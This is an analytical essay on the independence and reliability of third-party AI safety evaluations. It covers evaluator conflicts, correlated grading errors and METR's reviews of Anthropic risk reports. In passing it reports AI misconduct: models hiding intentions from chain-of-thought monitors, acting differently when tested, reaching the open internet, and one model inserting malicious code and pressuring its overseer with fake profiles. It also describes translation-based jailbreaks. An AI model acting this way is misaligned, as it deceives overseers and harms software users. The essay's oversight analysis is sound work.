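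### Who decides what the public reads

A well-placed evaluator is of little use to the public if the developer can suppress the findings. Developers can ask for corrections, black out confidential passages, edit the text or refuse to let the evaluator publish. Anthropic, for instance, could have vetoed METR's review of its August risk report.

If a developer can secretly withhold reports, adding evaluators can make the published claims less reliable. Suppose that 20% of models have a serious flaw, that each evaluator independently finds it 80% of the time, and that nobody raises a false alarm. If the developer hires one evaluator, a published clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 5%. If it secretly hires ten and publishes a single clean report, the chance is still 18%, because at least one of the ten would probably miss a flaw. If all ten published clean reports, the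 chance would be close to zero.

Readers could allow for this if they knew how many evaluators the developer had hired, but developers' agreements with evaluators are usually private. Brundage and colleagues write that the public can rarely tell whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings. They would let developers correct factual errors but not influence conclusions. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor.

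AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for similar protections. Evaluators would have full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose what access they had. The letter also asks developers to embed several organizations and let them report where they disagree, which would make it harder to publish only the most reassuring view.

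### From access to evidence

Evaluators with good access can still produce a worthless report. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title and discusses how to make evaluation results useful now that key AI companies have committed to letting outside evaluators see their operations. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

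A favorable report is evidence of safety only if the evaluator would have been less likely to write it about an unsafe model. Suppose 20% of models are flawed. An evaluator spends a month inside a company but has no good test for the flaw that matters, so it passes 95% of sound models and 90% of flawed ones. Its favorable report lowers the chance that a model is flawed only from 20% to 19%. A favorable report from an outsider with far less access, who passes 95% of sound models but only half of the flawed ones, would lower it to 12%.

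In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk about verifying developers' claims. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, is mainly concerned with the risk of humans losing control of AI. Developers' claims about that risk are too vague to confirm or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape control. A model can score well on alignment tests because its training taught it to pass them.

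Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to work more like scientists by forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Developers could then learn from one another's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately with competitors. Independent scientists could join the debate about safety standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one.

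This last benefit partly addresses ratings shopping. Leniency is hard to detect when an evaluator publishes only a verdict, but if the evidence is public too, other experts can check whether the verdict follows from it. They still can't see evidence that an evaluator left out or never looked for, and Cotra accepts that they have to trust evaluators not to lie.

Brundage and colleagues put less faith in publication because they think many important details are rightly confidential and need experts to interpret them, so the public has to rely on auditors who have seen what it can't. Cotra agrees that full openness is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on its methods, but not its code or prompts. The disagreement is mostly about what to do first. Cotra's order makes more sense for broad claims, such as "the risk is low", than for narrow ones that an auditor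 can already check.

### The price of being let in

The main objection to relying on well-placed evaluators is that they need the developer's goodwill to remain so. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes an invented evaluator who fears he will lose a job offer and future invitations if his report is unfavorable. Bak-Coleman argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, can't deal with this pressure. A rule can forbid developers from paying for favorable reports, but it is hard to prove why a developer didn't invite someone back.

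Little direct evidence shows how often such fears change what evaluators write. A reader's comment on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives only a secondhand account of people at evaluation organizations who worry about losing access if they speak out. Evaluators' dependence on companies for access is easier to document. When Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a U.S. government center test their models, The Next Web reported that companies could withdraw from such agreements at any time and that no statute required testing before release. Even a government evaluator may therefore have a reason to avoid offending the companies.

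How much this matters depends on how often fear keeps an evaluator quiet. Suppose an insider has an 80% chance of finding a flaw, while an outsider has a 30% chance and always publishes. The insider is more likely to inform the public only if they report at least 38% of the flaws they find (0.3/0.8). With two independent outsiders, that threshold rises to 64%. Five would have an 83% chance of finding the flaw, so they would be more likely to inform the public than an insider who reports everything. But for flaws that leave no trace outside the company, an insider who sometimes stays quiet is still better than any number of outsiders.

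Outsiders also depend partly on developers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research* points out that researchers need accounts to use most AI systems, and that companies can restrict those accounts. Many companies also block the kinds of requests that a safety researcher would want to try. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbors for people who do this research in good faith. Researchers who run a downloaded model on their own computers are safer, since the developer can't take it back, but many of the most capable models can't be downloaded.

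In Gujarat's new system, plants had to accept whichever auditor they were assigned, so auditors could enter without needing to please the owners. An AI evaluator with a similar right of entry would have an insider's view and much less to fear from publishing. Developers have so far granted access at their own discretion, and they can grant it this way to many evaluators without making any of them independent.

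## How independent AI evaluators are of one another

Ten evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are worth fewer than three independent ones. Nobody knows the correlation among real AI evaluators, but there is evidence of several conditions that would raise it. Only a few organizations do this work, some of them share donors and colleagues, and they often use the same tests.

### A small field

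*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, traced the evaluations in 75 public system cards to the organizations that ran them and to those organizations' funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, leaving about 166 others, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly in different developers' cards, and some received funding from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

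The rest of the money came largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Funding was significantly more concentrated than it would have been if grants had gone to evaluators at random. The map shows only what evaluators and funders disclose, so the true concentration could be higher or lower.

Brundage and colleagues also describe a small field. They give METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the security company Irregular as examples of private evaluators, and UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, as examples of government ones. Many of these groups concentrate on particular risks, which makes them less likely to share a blind spot but leaves few evaluators for each risk. If a system card names five evaluators and only one tested for biological weapons, the other four can't offset its errors.

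When one evaluator works for many developers, its errors can affect the assessments of all of them. METR has worked on risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If one of its methods understated risk, readers could be too confident in the safety of all five companies' models. They might still rank the companies correctly, since the same error would affect each of them and a shared method makes comparison easier.

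Some evaluators are also connected to each other. UK AISI is one of METR's partners and funders, although a reader of a system card would probably count them as two separate checks. Founders Pledge, a grantmaking charity, gave Apart Research $200,000 to evaluate how AI models manipulate people, for use by the European Union's AI Office. Founders Pledge also funds work by FAR.AI on the same subject for the same office.

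Sometimes one donor provides much of an organization's money. Epoch AI makes FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. Its *Funders* page lists more than $34 million in grants since March 2025 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

Groups with the same funder can make similar mistakes even if the funder doesn't interfere. Donors tend to choose groups whose views on AI risk they find convincing, so the groups may share assumptions before they receive any money. But knowing who funds two groups isn't enough to tell how similar their errors are, since they could use very different methods despite sharing a donor, or run the same test with different donors.

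### The dispute over common ties

Evaluators' personal and financial ties became a political issue in 2026. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives thought existing evaluators were too close to the leading AI companies. Critics had also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers, and has devoted a lot of both to reducing AI risk.

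One of the lead outside investigators of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also just left for METR. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models.

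METR has not accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses a significant amount of free computing from developers, in the form of tokens.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced ties among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluation group. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if inspectors of BP and Shell had similar ties to those companies. He also quotes METR's test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust" in the assessment.

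In his second post, Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's independence standard would miss many such ties. By his reading, its employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. Donors to evaluators may also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Social ties may affect evaluators' independence as much as money does. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works in Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic.

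Most of this criticism concerns evaluators' independence from developers, but the same ties could make evaluators less independent of one another. People who share an office, or have worked for the same organizations, may worry about the same risks and hear one another's conclusions before they publish. Shared views would affect a broad judgment about catastrophic risk more than the result of a hacking test. Any shared bias could go in either direction, because friends at a developer could make evaluators too reassuring and a background in effective altruism could make them too alarmed. None of these critics identifies a finding that an evaluator changed because of such ties.

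Evaluators from outside this circle might notice different problems. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defense contractor Booz Allen, told Axios that many evaluations fail to measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary with the prompt. "They all lean into that performance-only view of the world," he said. His company sells evaluations, so he has a reason to criticize everyone else's, but adding similar evaluators wouldn't fix the kind of shared omissions he describes.

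### Shared benchmarks and software

If most benchmarks come from a few sources, evaluators are more likely to use the same ones. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) compared the organizations that make AI models with those that make the benchmarks that test them. Model-making had spread across more countries and organizations, but influence over benchmarks had become more centralized. Three countries produced 83% of the benchmarks.

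The study's Gini coefficient for benchmark influence was 0.89, on a scale from 0 (everyone has equal influence) to 1 (one participant has all of it). The researchers inferred influence from a network of benchmarks, authors and institutions, so the figure doesn't show how often safety evaluators use each benchmark. In their simulation, concentration fell when more new benchmarks entered the field.

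Evaluators also share the software that runs tests and scores the answers. UK AISI's Inspect, Stanford's HELM and lm-eval-harness are all free for anyone to use. If one of these programs marked correct answers as wrong, every evaluator who relied on it could publish the same incorrect result. However, a program with more users has more people who might notice the bug. Shared software also makes results easier to compare, because it removes some accidental differences between evaluators.

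Even evaluators who use different benchmarks and software can all overestimate a model's safety if the model behaves better whenever it detects a test.

### The developer's list of harms

Many safety tests begin with a list of things a model should not do. If every evaluator uses a list written by the developers, they will all miss whatever the developers left out. For example, UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5 showed that the safeguards failed on malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, but it couldn't reveal a kind of misuse that OpenAI hadn't thought of.

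Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the list of harms an evaluation tests for and the harms that occur in use. Some studies have found that automated red-teaming finds more flaws than people do and costs less. Gaikwad accepts this for flaws within a fixed list, but argues that searching the list more thoroughly won't reveal what it omits. Finding a missing harm usually takes someone who knows a place or language where it occurs.

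Other fields have had similar gaps. Academic cryptographers spent about two decades concentrating on mathematics. When the security researcher Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in 1993, he found that almost all of it exploited badly built systems and careless procedures rather than weaknesses in the mathematics. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

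Gaikwad tested whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that anyone can download, responds less safely to harmful requests in other languages than in English. The test used 75 requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. A translation program translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and a second Meta model judged whether each answer was safe. The model gave no unsafe answers in English. In the other languages, it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests, or 9.3%.

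If the true rates were equal, a difference this large in that direction would occur about 0.13% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that suggests, because the 375 requests are the same 75 requests in five translations, so their results may not be independent. The judging model also made mistakes, which nobody measured, and no Yoruba speaker checked the six Yoruba answers behind one of the highest rates. Gaikwad presents the experiment as proof that a gap exists, not as an estimate of its size.

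The experiment also tests only part of the argument. Its requests came from a standard list, so it shows that English tests can miss listed harms when people ask in other languages, but not how many harms the list leaves out.

Developers can add harms to their lists after people report them, and this seems to help. In 2023, another team broke GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time with requests in less common languages. Gaikwad later saw a far lower rate, though the methods and models differed. But Gaikwad notes that incident databases rely mostly on English-language news, so a developer that depends on them will learn of some harms late or never, as will any evaluator who uses that developer's list.

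### Reading the developer's results first

The Frontier Model Forum describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm developers' evaluations and safety claims. An evaluator asked to confirm a result usually knows it before starting. Knowing it can save time and expose errors, but may also bias the evaluator toward the developer's conclusion. If several evaluators are biased this way, their errors will be correlated even if they never read one another's work.

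Suppose that the developer and ten outside evaluators each estimate the probability of a serious flaw, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each evaluator then publishes a weighted average, giving a weight of w to the developer's estimate and 1 − w to their own. The correlation between any two evaluators' published errors is:

r = w² / [w² + (1 − w)²]

If the evaluators give the developer's estimate half the weight, r is 0.5. Each published estimate becomes more accurate, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points instead of 10. But the average of all ten becomes less accurate. Its standard deviation is 5.2 points, compared with 3.2 if the evaluators had ignored the developer. If they give the developer's estimate a quarter of the weight, r is 0.1 and the standard deviation of the average is 3.4 points, nearly as good as if they had ignored it.

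Bias is a more serious problem. If the developer understates the risk by 10 points and every evaluator gives the developer's estimate half the weight, the evaluators will all understate the risk by 5 points, and adding more evaluators won't reduce that error.

Evaluators who run tests could avoid this by submitting sealed estimates. Reviewers of a risk report have to read the developer's argument to check it, but they could at least write down beforehand which evidence would persuade them.

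### Language models as judges

A large test can produce thousands of answers, so evaluators often use a language model to grade them. Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so three organizations' results may not be independent even if each organization uses a different model.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. They used results from two public leaderboards:

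| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models made more similar errors if they came from the same company, had the same basic design or were similar in size. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when the researchers adjusted for these factors. Some of this may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two good models that correctly answered a question with a wrong key would both be marked as making the same error.

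A judge that makes similar errors to the model it grades overstates that model's accuracy. Suppose both get the same 20 questions wrong, and each question has three wrong options. If they chose among those options at random, they would pick the same one on about seven questions. If they agree 60% of the time, the judge will mark 12 wrong answers as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is wrong.

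Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied whether judges favor models that resemble them. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers needed a measure that allows for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In a simple version of Goel and colleagues' similarity measure, which records only whether each answer is right or wrong, two independent models with 90% accuracy would match on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually matched on 91%, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

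The researchers had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to questions from a set of 8,707, without showing the judges the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Choosing a judge from another company may therefore not remove the bias if the two models are still similar. Like Kim and colleagues, the researchers found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

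Newer results suggest that using several judges doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. A vote can lose to the best model partly because the other models are weaker. But if 15 models were each right only 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

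*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper on panels of model judges titled *Nine judges, two effective votes*. Nine judges would be equivalent to two independent ones if their errors had a correlation of about 0.44, according to the formula for the effective number of evaluators.

These studies mostly used questions with known answers, whereas a judge in a safety test may have to decide whether instructions for making a weapon would work. Judges could share errors more or less often in such tests. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against answers known to be right or wrong. For dangerous subjects, establishing which answers are right requires human experts, who are scarce and expensive.

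### How often evaluators disagree

If evaluators mostly copied one another, their published results should be close together. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, collected about 102,000 public test results from 30 organizations, which makes it possible to check. Few results had more than one source, but in 181 cases several organizations had reported the same measure for the same model on the same benchmark. The researchers flagged a disagreement if:

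(highest score − lowest score) / full range of the scale > 5%

By this standard, the organizations disagreed in 94 of the 181 cases, or 51.9%. On MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, three organizations' scores for GPT-5 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, another benchmark, Hugging Face scored Llama 3.2 at 20.9% and Arcadia Impact scored it at 61.8%.

The disagreement rate depends on which results are compared. Among all model-benchmark pairs reported by more than one party, only 7.2% had a flagged disagreement, apparently because most had no comparable scores on the same measure. The 51.9% figure is therefore more useful, but it comes from a small and unusual group of results.

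Such disagreements don't show that evaluators formed independent judgments, because the organizations may have run the tests differently. One might let a model write a long chain of reasoning while another cuts it off early. This is hard to check because about 96% of the results in the collection are reported without the maximum answer length, and about 94% without the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

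Some organizations may have tested different models or used different benchmarks. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, which could explain much of the gap on MMLU-Pro. Reuel and colleagues used software to match the different names that organizations give to the same benchmark. In a sample they checked by hand, the software was right only 77.4% of the time, so some of the 181 cases could combine different benchmarks.

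Scores can also differ by chance. On a benchmark with 30 questions, two extra correct answers raise the score by 6.7 percentage points, enough to count as a disagreement. The gap between the highest and lowest scores will tend to grow as more organizations report results, even if none becomes less accurate.

Even with identical settings, the amount of disagreement would not reveal how independent the evaluators were. If two evaluators' errors have the same standard deviation, σ, and a correlation of r, and neither is more biased than the other, then:

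typical gap between them = σ × √[2(1 − r)]

Two evaluators whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 7.1 points would typically differ by about 10 points. Two whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.5 would differ by the same amount. Someone has to know the right answer to tell these cases apart. A bias that both evaluators share would not affect the gap.

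Agreement is just as hard to interpret, since one organization may have republished another's number. The scores are also mostly from capability benchmarks, and organizations could agree on those while disagreeing about how dangerous a model is.

Nobody seems to have measured herding among AI evaluators. Economists' tests for herding among stock analysts need many dated forecasts of the same quantity and a known outcome, which AI risk assessments rarely provide. The ways evaluators' errors could become correlated are well documented, but the effect on their conclusions is not.

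## Whether outside reviews have corrected developers' risk claims

The most direct evidence on outside scrutiny comes from the few cases in which a developer made a claim about risk and someone outside the company published a review of it. In most of these, METR was reviewing Anthropic. The cases show which mistakes a reviewer caught, what the reviewer had to see to catch them, and whether the developer then changed anything, but not what happens when the number of evaluators rises from one to five.

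### The first sabotage review

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, meaning actions a misaligned model takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It considered nine ways the harm could come about, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. It also argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

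In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), METR agreed with the conclusion. METR had much more information than the public because Anthropic gave it the unredacted draft, a draft of a parallel review by an internal team, sample data from alignment tests, and answers to follow-up questions. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could inspect METR's text before publication, and METR reports that the company changed nothing.

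Anthropic also showed METR everything it had redacted from its report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR thought they were, but recommended summarizing some of the redacted evidence about the models' capabilities. The final version included more about that evidence.

The most important correction came after METR listed the assumptions its assessment depended on and asked Anthropic to confirm them. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, which would falsely reassure anyone monitoring the reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on this text had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of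 the report.

An outside reviewer's correction thus made a risk report more accurate and less reassuring before it was published. Someone who compared only the final report with METR's main findings would miss this, but METR described the exchange in an appendix. Other corrections of this kind have probably never been made public.

The review also became less critical as Anthropic and METR exchanged drafts. An earlier version listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final one listed 9 minor and 3 significant. At least 11 of the original 23 issues were gone, and some of the final ones were new. Anthropic's revisions account for many of the removals, though METR may also have changed its mind about some issues.

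Significant issues remained, but they did not affect METR's conclusion. METR thought Opus 4 might have learned to act on misaligned goals, or to recognize a test, without writing about it. Anthropic also hadn't explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage the company's safety research. METR repeatedly discounted such worries because Opus 4 was not very capable. That argument is reasonable, but it weakens as models become more capable.

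A dishonest developer could still have misled METR, despite the access METR had. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computation behind its models had grown. It also wanted to check the company's checklist answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. By publication it had completed only one interview, in which it found no substantial inconsistency.

### A conclusion that outran its evidence

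In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had revised the report between February 11 and March 3, and METR expected it to update the public version to match.

The next review, in May, was much more critical. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR agreed with that conclusion but judged the evidence for it inadequate. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report.

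Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one.

In a small survey, one answer can matter. Suppose a company asks 16 employees whether a model could do their job, and 15 say no and one doesn't reply. With 15 noes out of 15, the 95% upper limit on the share of all staff who would say yes is 18%, because (1 − 0.18)^15 is about 0.05. If the company counts the missing reply as a no, the limit falls to 17%, which makes the result look slightly better than it is. If the missing person would have said yes, the limit rises to 26%. The small sample is a bigger problem than the miscount, because the limit is 18% even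 when everyone who replies says no.

METR's other main criticism was that Anthropic had considered only full automation of research. A model that can't replace researchers might still speed them up a lot, and faster progress could add to the danger. This became the main issue in METR's November review.

METR accepted the "very low" rating because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 came out, including its own tests and a lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The tests are better evidence than the lack of reports, since a company that had automated its research might not announce it.

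After Anthropic proposed changes, METR updated its review to cover the version it expected the company to publish. METR had access to non-public material, but this time it didn't assess whether the company's redactions were justified. METR still judged the evidence inadequate in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

This review didn't change the rating, so in a narrow sense it didn't make the claim more accurate. But it showed readers that the rating deserved less confidence than Anthropic's argument suggested. A developer that reaches the right rating from weak evidence is also more likely to get the next one wrong.

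### Two reviews of one risk report

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, on different sections and with very different access. The first, published on October 20, covered misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had engaged them before it announced fuller access for evaluators, and they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. METR made minor changes, mostly to wording, after feedback from Anthropic, but did not alter its conclusions.

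Anthropic had raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" two months before that review, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, so the review can't explain the change. Outsiders played a part in some of those events. According to a letter from the office of U.S. Representative Casar, Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The company began checking its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

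*Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a wider search found four tests in which models had reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests, so outsiders can introduce errors as well as find them.

UK AISI made its own disclosure about Claude Mythos 5 on August 4, ten days before the risk report came out. Another letter from the Office of Rep. Casar describes the worst case, in which the model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used fake profiles to pressure the person overseeing it. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that this influenced the rating. Anthropic seems to have changed its rating because tests went wrong, not because a reviewer found a flaw in its argument.

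METR's second review went much deeper. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR calling its access "unprecedented". That access included data on training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

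METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and whether the company had crossed a threshold in its safety policy. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the relevant part of the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would make in two at the baseline rate, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because that may not double the rate at which models improve.

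### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

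METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, and Zinner reports that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. The public wording, "less than 2", was true of Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 and would not have known that Anthropic thought the factor might already be above 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

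METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold by that date. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it. METR therefore mainly objected to how certain the public claim sounded.

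METR also made its own estimate of the pace of progress. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many test scores. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2.

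Other reasonable analytic choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure of this too.

Mowshowitz writes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With only the public models, one could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Without access to internal models, an outsider who tested every model on the day of its release would still lack some of the most relevant data.

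The public can't check most of what METR saw. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on redacted material. METR also wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgment as well as its honesty.

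### Anthropic changes its position

Five days after METR's reviews came out, Anthropic announced in a filing with U.S. securities regulators that it had met the threshold. The filing was part of the company's preparations to sell shares to the public. Anthropic said it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

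Anthropic changed its filing around the time of METR's review, which suggests but does not show that METR prompted the changes. Zinner compared the versions of the filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. METR's staff finished their work at the company on October 29. On November 2, Anthropic added that it had previously failed to notice one in time, and by then it was saying that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published on November 5. On November 10, Anthropic declared the threshold met and removed a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded it.

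But Anthropic didn't cite METR's review as a reason, and it had other reasons. Companies that mislead investors in a share offering can face lawsuits, which encourages caution. Anthropic was also getting new data throughout this period. In its November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic still said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. That statement is compatible with the filing, which concerns the future course of research rather than one model.

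The November decision also doesn't show that the August claim was false, because the August report covered the period up to July 15, while the filing was about expected progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought METR's published evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but wasn't on the project and hadn't seen the redacted material.

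A forecast is also harder for outsiders to review than a measurement. METR could check Anthropic's arithmetic on past progress, but the company's forecasts for future models were among the things it couldn't publish. As Zinner notes, Anthropic didn't identify those models in the filing, or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

### When outsiders confirm a claim

Some outside reviews support claims the developer has already made. On December 1, 2026, UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, and the institute said its result supported that rating.

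The confirmation is informative because the test could have come out differently. UK AISI had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. But the conditions favored the attackers, because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do than of what they would do to a well-defended company.

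The claim that outsiders confirmed here was also an alarming one. People usually worry that developers understate risk, and agreement about a danger the developer has announced is weak evidence that outsiders would catch one it had played down.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and retrain. It claimed that the larger model would not reach the company's "High" danger level in biology or cybersecurity, even after OpenAI staff had deliberately trained it for misuse. Outside experts, including METR, reviewed the method before OpenAI published the claim. According to OpenAI's model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. For example, OpenAI added training data and replaced an outdated virology test.

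The conclusion stayed the same, but the tests supporting it were better. The reviewers were commenting on a method, which OpenAI could change within weeks, and they had ranked their recommendations by urgency. OpenAI accepted three-quarters of the urgent ones but only 2 of the other 10. These figures come from the company, and they don't show whether the rejected recommendations mattered more than the accepted ones.

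### Eleven months without filters

None of these reviews covered the platforms where one of the largest errors in Anthropic's earlier safety claims occurred. Contractors use these platforms to talk to the company's models and rate the answers, but its biological-weapons classifiers had not been running there. About 50,000 people had access. According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging, so the staff who review suspicious chats received no alerts. The gap lasted about eleven months, until April 2026, and The Next Web does not credit an outside evaluator with finding it.

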